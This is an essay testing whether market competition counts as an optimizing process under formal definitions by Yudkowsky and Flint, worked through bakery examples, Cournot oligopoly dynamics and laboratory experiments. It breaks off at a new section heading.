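# Testing Markets and Competition Against Formal Definitions of Optimizing Systems

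## What it means to say that competition optimizes

Competition is rivalry between parties, such as firms, states, research groups or organisms, for something they cannot all have. Economists and biologists have long argued that such rivalry can produce regular results that none of the rivals intended. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often go further and claim that competition steers the world towards particular outcomes that no competitor aims at, much as a search program closes in on an answer. Since 2008, several researchers in the same circles have tried to define optimization in a way that is general enough to include a growing tree but still excludes a bottle cap. With these definitions, one can test the claim about competition case by case.

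Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, gave the claim its best-known form. Alexander uses Moloch, a Carthaginian demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem, as a name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it. In the argument, several parties compete for some quantity X, and one finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else of value, such as leisure, safety or clean water. Parties that make the sacrifice prosper, while the rest die out. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, the sacrificed value is gone, and the parties go on to the next sacrifice. Alexander illustrates this with an island of rats who have time for art until their population reaches the limit the island can feed. A sect that drops art to spend more time foraging loses slightly fewer members in each generation, and after enough generations no rat makes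 art. Alexander argues that anyone who knows the incentives can predict what institutions will look like, just as anyone who knows the terrain can predict a river's course.

The essay lists fourteen examples and adds several more, but they do not all have the same form. In one, every citizen of an imaginary country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Nobody can safely stop alone, so the country is in what economists call an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing only their own behaviour. But nothing in the example moves a country without these rules towards adopting them, and if all the citizens stopped at once and trusted each other not to restart, nothing would bring the shocks back. Unlike the rats, which move towards an outcome, the citizens only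 stay in one. In other examples, such as scientists and journals failing to adopt more reliable methods, competition is too weak to force anyone to act, and Alexander describes only "a perverse failure to optimize."

Alexander does not think that competition always makes things worse. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please American buyers and attract Ethiopian workers, so its search for profit serves both. He worries, however, that profit can stop serving them. If a pesticide raises the yield but sickens customers who do not know about it, the plantation uses it anyway because it is more profitable. Robin Hanson, in *Earth: A Status Report*, replied that competition is not as bad as Alexander fears and deserves the credit for what has gone right in four billion years of life on Earth. They disagree about where competition leads, but neither doubts that it leads in some direction.

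*Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, an earlier thread on LessWrong, a forum where much of this literature appeared, took up that prior question. The opening post asked whether markets are a separate optimization process, alongside evolution and human intelligence, or only organise the intelligence of the people who trade in them. One commenter pointed to theorems showing that traders with well-behaved preferences and perfect information reach a result in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. No single trader produces that result, so the market adds something. Another commenter asked what markets maximise. A third thought people were using several criteria at once and proposed that everyone drop the word "optimization" and describe what they meant.

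### How competition changes a population

Part of the confusion comes from the word "competition," which covers three mechanisms. First, firms change their conduct in response to what their rivals do. Second, firms that do badly copy the methods of firms that do well. Third, some firms grow and others exit, which changes the mix of conduct in the market even if no firm changes its own. Copying and differential growth are both forms of selection, in which the make-up of a population changes because some members grow, survive or are imitated more than others. Alexander does not distinguish between them when remarking that fit companies "survive, expand, and inspire future efforts."

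Adjustment requires participants who can observe and respond, while exit works even on firms that learn nothing, provided that unprofitable firms close faster than equally unprofitable ones open. A commenter in the LessWrong thread objected to treating markets as a special case of evolution, because evolutionary theory concerns things that replicate and economics concerns agents that trade.

In an invented example, ten bakeries share a street, and each can open on any hour from four in the morning, when the ovens are first ready, to nine. Commuters buy from whichever shops open first, and there are enough of them to make opening early worthwhile. A baker who sees a neighbour open at six opens at five (adjustment). A baker with an empty shop adopts the hours of one with a queue (copying). A bakery that keeps opening at nine loses its trade and closes, and a baker who opens early takes over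 the premises (exit). All three mechanisms move opening times towards four o'clock, and once everyone opens at four, nobody gains by opening later. The example is as favourable as possible to the claim that competition steers, because all three mechanisms push the same way, which seldom happens in real cases.

### Risks that come from structure

The claim matters for AI because some harms have no obvious culprit. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts mostly sorted the risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives, and how these in turn shape the technology. Their historical example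 is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, the railways contributed to the war because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. A more recent example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors.

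A structural risk comes from the incentives and relations between actors, not from one actor's malice or one system's fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk roughly the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to find out why the slope became so steep than to identify what set it off. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, builds on this idea with concepts from research on complex systems. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* links it to what Andrew Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

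Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption about one agent is already a small claim about robustness, since it implies that the outcome stays much the same if a careful participant replaces a reckless one. This robustness is not enough to show steering, however. The situation of Alexander's shocked citizens is robust in the same way, because one brave dissenter changes nothing, but their country is not moving towards any particular outcome. Deciding whether a given structural risk involves a process that moves towards the harm, and returns to it after interference, requires a definition.

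### Yudkowsky's measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, proposed to measure optimization by how hard its result would be to hit by accident. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from a Toyota Corolla. It consists of roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and of all the ways to arrange those atoms only a minute fraction gives a car, let alone one as good as a Corolla. So one takes the outcome that actually occurred, collects all the possible outcomes that rank at least as high, and works out what share of the whole space they occupy. The smaller the share, the more optimization. Taking the logarithm turns the share into bits:

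bits(x) = −log₂ P₀(y ≽ x)

Here x is the outcome that occurred, y ≽ x means that outcome y ranks at least as high as x, and P₀ is the probability under the baseline, the distribution of outcomes one would expect without the process under study. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later LessWrong post, gives an example in which someone achieves the second best of eight outcomes that are equally likely under the baseline. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing as well by luck is 2/8 = 1/4, which gives −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. Each additional bit halves this probability, so 20 bits correspond to a probability of about one in a million.

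Besides the outcome itself, the formula takes a ranking of outcomes and a baseline. Yudkowsky lists both in a companion post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and both make the formula hard to apply to competition. With six possible opening hours each, the ten bakeries have 6¹⁰ arrangements, about 60 million. If the arrangements are ranked by how early the shops open, and the baseline is that every baker picks an hour at random, the arrangement in which all ten open at four scores log₂ 6¹⁰, or about 26 bits. If the baseline is instead that each baker would have an even chance of opening at four without rivals, because that is when the dough is ready, the same arrangement scores 10 bits. And if the arrangements are ranked by how long the bakers can sleep, that arrangement scores zero, because it comes last and every arrangement is at least as good.

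A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the baseline is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a measure that counts the desert taco as the greater feat must already include a theory of what would have happened anyway. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Alex Altair (2023) suggests running the same system from many starting states and comparing the case of interest with their average. This partial remedy corrects for systems that climb the ranking by default, but it does not show what a market would look like without competition. Possible baselines for that include firms that choose at random, firms that cannot see each other and a single monopolist, and each gives a different number.

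Another objection is that the formula ignores time, trials and resources, so an exhaustive search scores as well as a clever shortcut. Yudkowsky keeps the measure and treats efficiency separately, defining intelligence as efficient optimization. Because the formula applies to a single outcome, it can also give a high score to luck. If the ten bakers drew their opening hours from a hat and all drew four, the street would score the same 26 bits, even though their hours would be scattered again the next morning.

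Yudkowsky does not count cyclic change as optimization, and such cycles are common in competition. In evolution, gene variant A can beat variant B, which beats C, which beats A. A population going through this cycle keeps changing, and each new variant beats the one it replaces, but the population does not move up any consistent ranking.

### Flint's definition

In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards one of a set of configurations, the target set, from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction. The system must keep tending towards the same target set despite perturbations, which are outside changes to its state while it runs. The target set may hold one configuration or many, as long as it is small relative to the basin. Flint treats the whole as one closed physical system and does not assume that some part of it, such as a mind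 or an engine, optimizes the rest. The definition therefore suits competition, where by hypothesis nobody aims at the result.

The leading example is a program that computes the square root of two. It keeps a current estimate x and reduces (x² − 2)² by stepping downhill, where the slope is 4x(x² − 2). With a step of 0.05 times the slope and a first guess of 1, the estimates are 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and so on towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 partway through, the next step gives 1.2 and the sequence continues from there. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer if someone changed their data like this while they were running.

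Flint describes the basin here as every number the computer can store, but this is too broad. If the estimate is overwritten with 3, the next step lands on −1.2, and the program then moves toward −1.414, the negative root. An estimate of exactly zero never moves, because the slope there is zero. Even in the model case, one has to find the edges of the basin by trial, and Flint grants that every basin has an edge beyond which the system no longer returns.

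Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions:

- Robustness is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system, and the size of the disturbance it can absorb, before it loses its tendency towards the target.
- Duality is the extent to which one can separate a part that optimizes from a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase scores high. Moving the vase makes little difference, while small damage to the robot ends the whole business.
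- Retargetability is the possibility of giving the system a different target by a microscopic change, such as altering a few memory cells in the robot so that it carries the vase elsewhere.

A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimizing system because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts, even if something pushes it along the way. It is a weak case, since turning the ball into a cube would stop it, and adding a robot to carry the ball past obstacles would make the system more robust. Flint places such systems on a continuous scale. A tree is a much stronger case. Full-grown trees make up a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the atoms in a sealed plot of ground, yet the plot moves towards one of them from a seed or a sapling, even after someone cuts off a branch or the trunk. The tree also does not divide clearly into an optimizer and a thing being optimized,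 because DNA, roots and leaves all take part in the process.

Billiard balls in motion come to rest too, but if you move one during the shot, they come to rest somewhere else, so there is no target set that they reach despite the interference. A satellite isn't an optimizing system either, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. Daniel Filan had earlier used a bottle cap to challenge definitions based on improbability. A cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, a far smaller space than the room outside, yet nobody would call it an optimizer. Flint replies that the water starts inside and stays inside, so the basin is no larger than the target set, and that a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

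A practice that has lasted a long time in a competitive field may be like a tree, which can recover when disturbed, or like a capped bottle, which holds its water but can't bring it back once it is removed. The practice's persistence alone doesn't show which it is. Finding out requires moving a few participants away from the practice and watching whether they return to it.

### Objections

The definition may be too broad, since it covers even a metal bar heated at one end, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution and after almost any disturbance. In the theory of dynamical systems this is an attractor, a set of states towards which a system tends from many starting points, and Flint acknowledges that an optimizing system is very nearly the same thing. *Defining optimization*, an undated page from the agent-foundations group Dovetail, accepts this consequence ("we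 tend to bite this bullet") and treats agents as the interesting cases. Some critics object that a definition without learning in it puts pandemics and runaway warming in the same class as AI. In their view, AI is dangerous because a capable agent can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it will face. The breadth matters little for the claim about competition, which never required markets to be agents, but it makes a positive answer less informative. Showing that a market is an optimizing system may show only that it resembles a ball in a valley, and the interesting results then concern how robust the market is and whether anything can retarget it.

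The result also depends on how one describes the system. Suppose that each of the ten doors on the bakers' street can be any of sixteen colours, and that a caretaker paints them all white every night. Including the door colours in the description multiplies the number of starting states by 16¹⁰, about a trillion, but leaves the target set the same size. On a random baseline, the street gains 40 bits that have nothing to do with bread. One proposed remedy is to require the simplest adequate description, but people can also disagree about which description is simplest. For competition, a more modest remedy is to use only the variables named in the original claim (prices, quantities, market shares, safety spending) and to choose them before looking at the result.

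In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Optimization*, Hanson raised the deeper worry that any behaviour optimizes some preferences unless one restricts the possible preferences in advance. Without such a restriction, one can call whatever a market did last year its target. Yudkowsky replied that a claim about preferences is useful only when it makes predictions beforehand, or at least makes some outcomes more surprising than others, and that most things worth calling optimizers have preferences that stay stable for longer than we watch them. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, we use part of the evidence to establish that there is an optimizer, part to infer its target and part to infer its strength. The theory is worthwhile only if it then explains more evidence than we used to build it. A coin that always lands heads does not qualify as an optimizer, because "it always lands heads" is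 a shorter theory.

The same dispute ran through the LessWrong thread on markets. One participant complained that people observe a phenomenon and then assign it an objective. Rising world output, for example, does not show that the economy maximises output. Another conceded that biologists do something similar when they infer fitness from the survival and reproduction of earlier generations, but defended the practice because they then use fitness to predict those of later generations. This reply seems right, and a claim about competition can meet the same standard if we infer the target from one set of observations and test it on another.

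The phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant for a single disturbance in a fully specified model. If a system reaches the target from every state in the basin, a perturbation that leaves it inside the basin only gives it a new starting state. The phrase is still worth keeping for two reasons. First, disturbances can arrive faster than the system recovers, so a market that would settle in a month may never settle if it is disturbed every week. Second, nobody can restart a real industry from a thousand different positions. An observer usually has one history with a few shocks in it, and those shocks are the only evidence about the basin.

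Flint's definition also excludes procedures that reach an answer in one step, such as a program that solves an equation by algebra. Some critics consider this a defect, because a problem like "make Y as large as possible" does not involve time. But requiring a path over time is useful for analysing competition, because textbook models often find the equilibrium by solving equations, without explaining how firms reach it. Such a model identifies a candidate target set, but whether the market moves towards it depends on a further assumption about how firms behave out of equilibrium.

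### Why there is no single score

*Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives a reason to doubt that any single number is a good measure of optimization. It works with utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome so that one can compare uncertain prospects by their averages. The scale and zero point of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The post lists six natural requirements. The measure should vary continuously, stay the same when one multiplies all utilities by a positive constant, stay the same when one adds a constant to them, be zero when expected utility is the same as under the baseline, rise whenever expected utility rises, and score a distribution as the average of the scores of its outcomes. Any measure that meets all six is expected utility on some choice of scale, with the zero set at the baseline,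 so it adds little information. Yudkowsky's measure meets three of the six. Scott Garrabrant's alternative gives up the averaging requirement. It defines the amount of optimization as the least disturbance of the baseline that would produce a result at least as good, where disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. An action that greatly disturbs the baseline for a small gain therefore scores low, because a smaller disturbance would have done as well.

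Dovetail's page still describes the definition of an optimizing system as an open research problem, with no accepted formal answer. There is therefore no settled standard for certifying that competition optimizes. The proposed definitions do provide separate criteria for assessing how well a particular case of competition fits.

### Five tests for a case of competition

A claim that competition optimizes needs a target set that is named in advance and is small relative to a stated baseline. For the bakeries, the ovens and the commuters are enough to identify the target, which is all ten opening at four, before anyone looks at the opening times. An observer who watches the street settle at six and then announces that competition favours six has not named a target in advance. The baseline has to be explicit because the size of the target depends on it, as the fall from 26 bits to 10 shows.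 Where nobody can defend a particular baseline, it is better to give the result under two or three of them than to report a single figure.

To test how wide the basin is, researchers should start a model from many positions, including extreme ones. The program for the square root of two, for example, fails when started from 3, but it can look reliable in tests that omit that value. Historical evidence usually covers fewer starting positions. If every street on record began with bakers who already rose at five, we can't infer from those records what would happen on a street where a guild had kept every baker from rising before nine.

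A process is robust only with respect to particular perturbations, so a claim of robustness needs to specify them. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (Bramson, 2008) shows how differently geneticists, engineers, statisticians and political scientists use the word. Altair proposes changing one dimension at a time, with the example of a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. One flips a single cell, runs the grid for a thousand steps, checks whether the pattern still functions, and repeats this for every cell. The equivalent for an industry is to move one price, remove one firm or replace one reckless manager with a cautious one. The result can depend on the change, since a process may survive the loss of any single firm but collapse when two merge.

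A perturbation changes a system's state but leaves its rules the same, while a rule change alters how the system moves from one state to the next. If one baker oversleeps for a week and opens at eight, that is a perturbation, and the street recovers from it. If the town council forbids opening before seven, that is a rule change, and the bakers will settle on seven with no tendency to return to four. Competition can therefore steer the street back to four after one baker's lapse, even though a council can move the opening time to seven. The same distinction applies to Alexander's river, where digging a canal changes the course but throwing in a bucket of water upstream does not.

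The boundary between the two is partly a choice, since Flint's closed system would also include the council. If the bakers lobby against the rule and the council repeals it within the year, then the rule was part of a larger system's state, and that system returned to its target. Alexander expects cases like this to be common, because people can alter incentives only when they have an incentive to do so. A study of a rule change therefore has to state whether the rule makers are outside the competition or part of it.

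One test is whether repeated runs end in the same place or chance explains the result. Drift is change produced by accumulated chance, with no systematic tendency towards any outcome, but it can look orderly. Suppose that three of the ten bakeries have red awnings and seven have blue, and that every month one shop, picked at random, repaints its awning to match another shop, also picked at random. The expected number of red awnings next month is the same as the number now. Yet the street always ends up in one colour, and the probability that the colour is red is 30 per cent, the share that red had at the start. Someone who saw only one street turn red might well look for an advantage that red had. Whether repeated runs end in the same place therefore depends on whether the claimed target was a uniform street, which every run produces, or a particular colour, which only some runs do.

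Bramson treats such questions with Markov models, which list a system's possible states and the probability of moving from any one to any other. A system is path dependent if repeated runs from the same start can end in different places depending on what happened early, which requires more than one possible ending. A path-dependent system can still be partly steered. For example, copying may pull the shops on a street strongly towards a common closing day, while chance decides whether that day is Sunday or Monday. Most of economic history has run only once, so testing it for path dependence requires finding separate markets that began alike. Without them, the test cannot be carried out.

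To say that competition optimizes, we need to identify the ranking that the process climbs and what fixed that ranking. It need not match anyone's idea of the good. On the bakers' street the ranking is by earliness, and it comes from the commuters' habits together with the ovens. If the process goes round in circles, like the gene variants that beat each other in turn, there is no ranking. If there is one, the next question is what could change it. A commenter in the thread on markets used the word "retargetability" for this years before Flint's essay, with a somewhat wider meaning. If the environment changes, natural selection takes a population in a new direction by the same mechanism, whereas it is hard to imagine a new meaning of "downhill" for water. The commenter allowed one exception, iron balls that roll on a table with movable magnets underneath. In a market, customers and lawmakers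 can change some of the conditions that set the ranking. If the commuters began to buy their bread on the way home, the same ten bakers would compete to close last, while watching and copying each other exactly as before.

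## Rival firms choosing how much to produce

In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot described a market in which a few firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. The more they make in total, the lower the price. Economists still use the model to study industries with few sellers, and it is simple enough that one can apply all five tests by hand.

Let the price be a − bQ, where Q is the total output of all n firms, and let each unit cost c to make. With a − c = 120 and b = 1, every unit earns a margin of 120 − Q, and firm i, which makes qᵢ units, earns

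πᵢ = qᵢ(120 − Q).

If a firm's rivals make R units in total, the firm earns most by making (120 − R)/2, its best reply. Two firms give best replies to each other only when both make 40, so this is the equilibrium, and each earns 40 × 40 = 1,600. Both would prefer to make 30 each and earn 1,800, because joint profit peaks at a total of 60. Total surplus, which adds the buyers' gains to the firms' profits, peaks at a total of 120, where price equals cost and the firms earn nothing. Economists call this outcome Walrasian. The equilibrium total of 80 lies between the two peaks.

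### The function that the firms climb

A monopolist maximises profit, and a fully competitive industry behaves as if someone were maximising total surplus. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asked whether a market with a few large sellers also behaves as if someone were maximising a "fictitious" function, and derived the conditions under which it does. For the two firms here the function is

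P = 120(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

The slope of P in q₁ is 120 − 2q₁ − q₂, which is also the slope of firm 1's profit in q₁, and the same holds for firm 2 and q₂. When only one firm changes its output, P therefore changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. Game theorists, following Monderer and Shapley (1996), call such a function a potential, and a game that has one a potential game.

Suppose that the two firms start from zero and take turns, each giving its best reply to the other's current output:

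| Outputs | Joint profit | Total surplus | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 | 3,600 | 5,400 | 3,600 |
| 60 and 30 | 2,700 | 6,750 | 4,500 |
| 45 and 30 | 3,375 | 6,188 | 4,725 |
| 45 and 37.5 | 3,094 | 6,497 | 4,781 |
| 40 and 40 (limit) | 3,200 | 6,400 | 4,800 |

P rises at every step, while joint profit and total surplus sometimes rise and sometimes fall. Neither firm cares about P, and a firm can raise it without knowing that it exists.

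For any number of firms, P equals total surplus minus half the sum of the squared outputs. With one firm, P is that firm's profit. With many small firms, the sum of squares is small and P is close to total surplus. Total equilibrium output therefore rises from 60 with one firm to 80 with two, 90 with three and 96 with four, and approaches 120 as the number of firms grows. Slade's two familiar cases are thus the ends of a range. P depends on the demand curve, the cost of production, the number of firms and each firm's concern for its own profit, so anyone who can change one of these can move the outputs at which P is highest. With two firms, for example, a tax of 15 per unit moves them from 40 each to 35 each.

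### When all firms reply at once

The equilibrium allows firms to adjust their output either in turn or all at once. In the process Cournot suggested, all firms adjust at once, each responding to what the others made in the previous round. Suppose that each of n firms makes d units more than its equilibrium output. Each firm then faces (n − 1)d extra units from its rivals, so in the next round it makes (n − 1)d/2 units less than its equilibrium output. Each round therefore multiplies the deviation by −(n − 1)/2, which is −1/2 for two firms, −1 for three and −3/2 for four. As Theocharis pointed out in 1960, output converges with two firms, cycles with three and diverges with four.

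If every firm starts two units above its equilibrium output, the output of each firm develops as follows:

| Round | Two firms (equilibrium 40) | Three firms (equilibrium 30) | Four firms (equilibrium 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 32 | 26 |
| 1 | 39 | 28 | 21 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 32 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 39.75 | 28 | 17.25 |
| 4 | 40.13 | 32 | 34.13 |
| 5 | 39.94 | 28 | 8.81 |
| 6 | 40.03 | 32 | 46.78 |
| 7 | 39.98 | 28 | 0 |
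| 8 | 40.01 | 32 | 60 |

Since output cannot fall below zero, the four firms end up alternating between making nothing and making 60 each, the amount a monopolist would choose.

With two firms, the basin of attraction includes every possible pair of starting outputs. Whatever they start with, both firms make at most 60 after one round, and each later round halves the distance to 40. A strike that stops one firm for a week is a perturbation from which the pair recovers. The arrival of a third firm is a rule change. It shifts the equilibrium from 40 each to 30 each, and if the firms reply simultaneously, they no longer tend to reach it.

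The four-firm market also has a potential, P, which reaches its maximum of 5,760 when each firm makes 24. Any one of the four replies in round 1 would have raised P if the other firms had kept their output unchanged, but together the replies overshoot the maximum, and P falls from 5,720 to 5,670. The equilibrium still has a basin, though an extremely thin one. If one firm makes 26, another makes 22 and the other two make 24, the total is 96, as in equilibrium, and the differences halve each round. If the total is off by any amount, the swings grow. Under a literal reading of Flint's definition, the final alternation between 0 and 60 is a small target set that the firms reach from almost everywhere, but Yudkowsky's exclusion of cycles rules it out.

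A potential does not guarantee convergence in other games either. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies potential games with randomly drawn payoffs. In games with two players and many possible actions, simultaneous replies soon end in a cycle of length two, close to two different equilibria. With three or more players, the paper's simulations usually reached an equilibrium quickly. Cournot's market shows the reverse pattern, so the number of competitors alone does not determine whether simultaneous replies settle down.

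Small changes to the process restore stability. If the four firms move only halfway to their best reply each round, the multiplier becomes −1/4, and outputs go from 26 to 23.5 to 24.13. Inertia also works. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, proved that four firms reach the equilibrium from any start if each has some chance, every round, of being stuck with its previous output. The proof relies on rounds in which only one firm is free to move. A long enough run of these amounts to taking turns, which raises a potential function to its maximum, where no firm has a reason to change its output. With a one-in-three chance of being stuck, simulated firms needed about 26 rounds on average to come within one per cent of the equilibrium. Whether competition brings four firms to a total of 96 therefore depends on when and how far they adjust, as well as on their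 incentives.

### How narrow the target is

Suppose each of two firms can choose any whole number of units from 0 to 120. There are 121² = 14,641 possible pairs of outputs. In nine of them, both firms are within one unit of 40, a margin that allows for best replies that are not whole numbers. If the baseline makes all pairs equally likely, the chance of getting one of these nine is about 1 in 1,627, which gives 10.7 bits.

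No output above 60 is ever a best reply. If firms that know this choose at random, there are only 61² possible pairs, and the figure drops to 8.7 bits. If the firms would have chosen something between 30 and 50 anyway, it is 5.6 bits. The figure is infinite if the baseline is two firms that ignore each other and produce 60 each, or a single owner who produces 30 at each firm, because the chance of landing near 40 is then zero. The more useful finding is that all 14,641 starting pairs lead to the same nine pairs, whatever the baseline.

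If the baseline is random choice and output pairs are ranked by joint profit, 2,501 pairs are at least as good as the equilibrium, where each firm produces 40. The equilibrium therefore scores only 2.5 bits. Ranked by total surplus, it scores less than one bit. By both rankings, the firms do little better than chance.

### Firms that copy the most profitable rival

To work out a best reply, a firm must know how the price responds to output. A firm without that knowledge can still copy the output of the rival that earned the most. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) examined firms that do this but, with a small probability, experiment or make a mistake. As experiments and mistakes become rarer, the share of time the market spends at the Walrasian outcome, where price equals cost, approaches one.

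Suppose two firms make 40 units each, and one then makes 60 by mistake. The margin falls from 40 to 20, so that firm earns 1,200 and its rival earns 800. Both earned 1,600 before, but under the copying rule each firm compares its profit with its rival's, not with its own past profit. The rival therefore copies the mistake, and both firms now make 60 and earn nothing. If one of them then makes 50 by mistake, it earns 500 while its rival earns 600. If it makes 70, it loses 700 while its rival loses 600. The rival copies neither mistake, because it does better than the firm that made it. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) states that, in general, one mistake is enough to reach the Walrasian outcome from any other common output, and leaving it takes more than one.

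Without mistakes, copying firms would stay at whatever common output they first reached, so the result would depend on where they began. Random errors lead them to the same output from any starting point. As they move from 40 each to 60 each, P falls from 4,800 to 3,600, whereas best-replying firms increase P. The demand curve and the costs are the same in both cases, and only how the firms respond to each other differs. A claim that "competition" drives output to a certain level is therefore incomplete without an assumption about how firms respond to each other.

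The theorem is also sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, found that if firms remember even one earlier period, the long-run outcomes fill an interval of quantities that begins at the Cournot quantity. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that if costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which all firms do the same thing recurs some fraction of the time. Yet in their experiments testing this sensitivity, the Walrasian outcome still predicted the results well.

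Ding and colleagues let firms change their rule as well as their output. Firms compare the average profit each rule has earned since its user adopted it, and switch to one that has done well. Suppose two copying firms have earned nothing for two rounds at 60 each, and one switches by mistake to best replies. It cuts its output to 30 and earns 900. Its rival earns 1,800 in that round but averages only 600 over the three rounds, so the new rule looks better and the rival may adopt it. Both firms then settle at 40. A single mistake can also move firms from best replies to copying, because a firm that starts copying when both produce 40 earns the same as before, and its rival may follow. If mistakes about rules are rarer than mistakes about output, the market has two long-run outcomes, best replies at the Cournot quantity and copying at the Walrasian quantity. If both kinds of mistake are equally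 common, a range of outputs persists, and with three or more firms it can include the output that maximises joint profit. The prediction of a single long-run outcome therefore depends on assuming that firms never change their rule.

### What people did in the laboratory

*Stability of the Cournot Process* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2002) tested Theocharis's result with 48 people in Berlin, who played in twelve four-firm markets for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output and each unit cost 1, so total output would be 79.2 at the Cournot equilibrium, 99 at the Walrasian equilibrium and 49.5 at the joint-profit maximum. Participants knew the demand and costs, and an on-screen calculator gave them the best reply on request. In half of the markets, everyone could change output every round. In the other half, each person had a one-in-three chance each round of having to repeat their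 previous output. If people had always given best replies, total output would have ended up swinging between 0 and 198 in the first group and settled at 79.2 in the second.

Both groups ended up close to the equilibrium output of 79.2. Over the last 20 rounds, mean total output was 84.0 in the markets with free adjustment and 82.6 in those with inertia, a difference that was not statistically significant. Output also varied less in the second half of the experiment. The equilibrium therefore predicted average output well, but participants did not follow the best-reply process that was supposed to determine whether markets reached it. They moved all the way to the best reply in only about 5 per cent of cases, and with free adjustment they moved away from it in about a fifth.

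Huck and colleagues estimated that people gave a weight of roughly 0.57 to the best reply and 0.43 to copying the average of the other firms. With four firms, this mixture multiplies a deviation in total output by about −0.4 each round, so the deviation dies out. The explanation fits only loosely, because it implies that high and low totals should tend to alternate, and in the markets with free adjustment successive totals were almost uncorrelated. Other markets are not always stable. In an experiment by Cox and Walker (1998), pairs of firms converged on an equilibrium that was stable in theory but almost never came near one that was unstable. When Rassenti and colleagues (2000) gave five firms very different costs, total output converged but the output of individual firms did not.

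The 1997 experiment varied what its 120 participants could see across five treatments. It again used four firms, 40 rounds and the same demand and costs, and every treatment had inertia. The figures in the first row are identical to those for the 2002 inertia markets, so the two papers apparently report the same sessions, which should count only once.

| What participants knew | Mean total output, last 20 rounds |
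|---|---|
| Demand and costs, and rivals' total output | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs, and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| A rough description of the market, and each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Their own profit only | 93.6 |
| Nothing about the market, but each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |

Participants who could compute best replies but could not see individual rivals came closest to the Cournot total of 79.2, although their mean output differed from it significantly at the 5 per cent level. Output was significantly higher when participants could also see who was earning most. When they had only a rough description of the market, copying the most profitable firm influenced their behaviour most, and average output did not differ significantly from the Walrasian 99. That average excludes one of the six markets, in which a single participant produced 99 or 100 units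 in 18 of the last 20 rounds. The results of the last treatment in the table fit neither theory. Its participants lost money in nearly every round, and the experimenters suspected that some had not understood the situation. Nobody colluded successfully, and the price exceeded the collusive level of 50.5 in only 12 of 1,200 market rounds.

Here, changing the rules so that firms could see each other's profits changed the outcome, even though demand, costs and the number of sellers stayed the same. Huck and colleagues noted that competition authorities often allow trade associations to publish only aggregate figures, fearing that firms will collude if they can watch each other. Their results suggested that publishing each firm's output and profit would make markets more competitive.

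That advice depends on how many rounds the firms play. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, extended the game to 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, with the same demand and costs. Participants saw every rival's output and profit but did not know the profit function. In the first 25 rounds, two-firm and four-firm markets both produced more than the Cournot total. After about 400 rounds, median output in the two-firm markets had dropped below the Cournot level, and it stayed between that and the collusive level. With four firms, output declined for about 600 rounds and then levelled off, with the median still above Cournot. A researcher who stopped the experiment at round 40 would have identified the wrong target for two-firm markets.

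Markets that began under the same conditions produced different outputs, which the medians do not show. Of the six two-firm markets, three sustained the output that maximises joint profit and three settled near the Cournot total. Of the six four-firm markets, three stayed near the Walrasian total and never fell to the Cournot total, while the other three reached the Cournot total at least some of the time. Six markets of each size are too few to tell whether early accidents or differences between the participants caused these different outcomes.

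## Buyers and sellers finding a price

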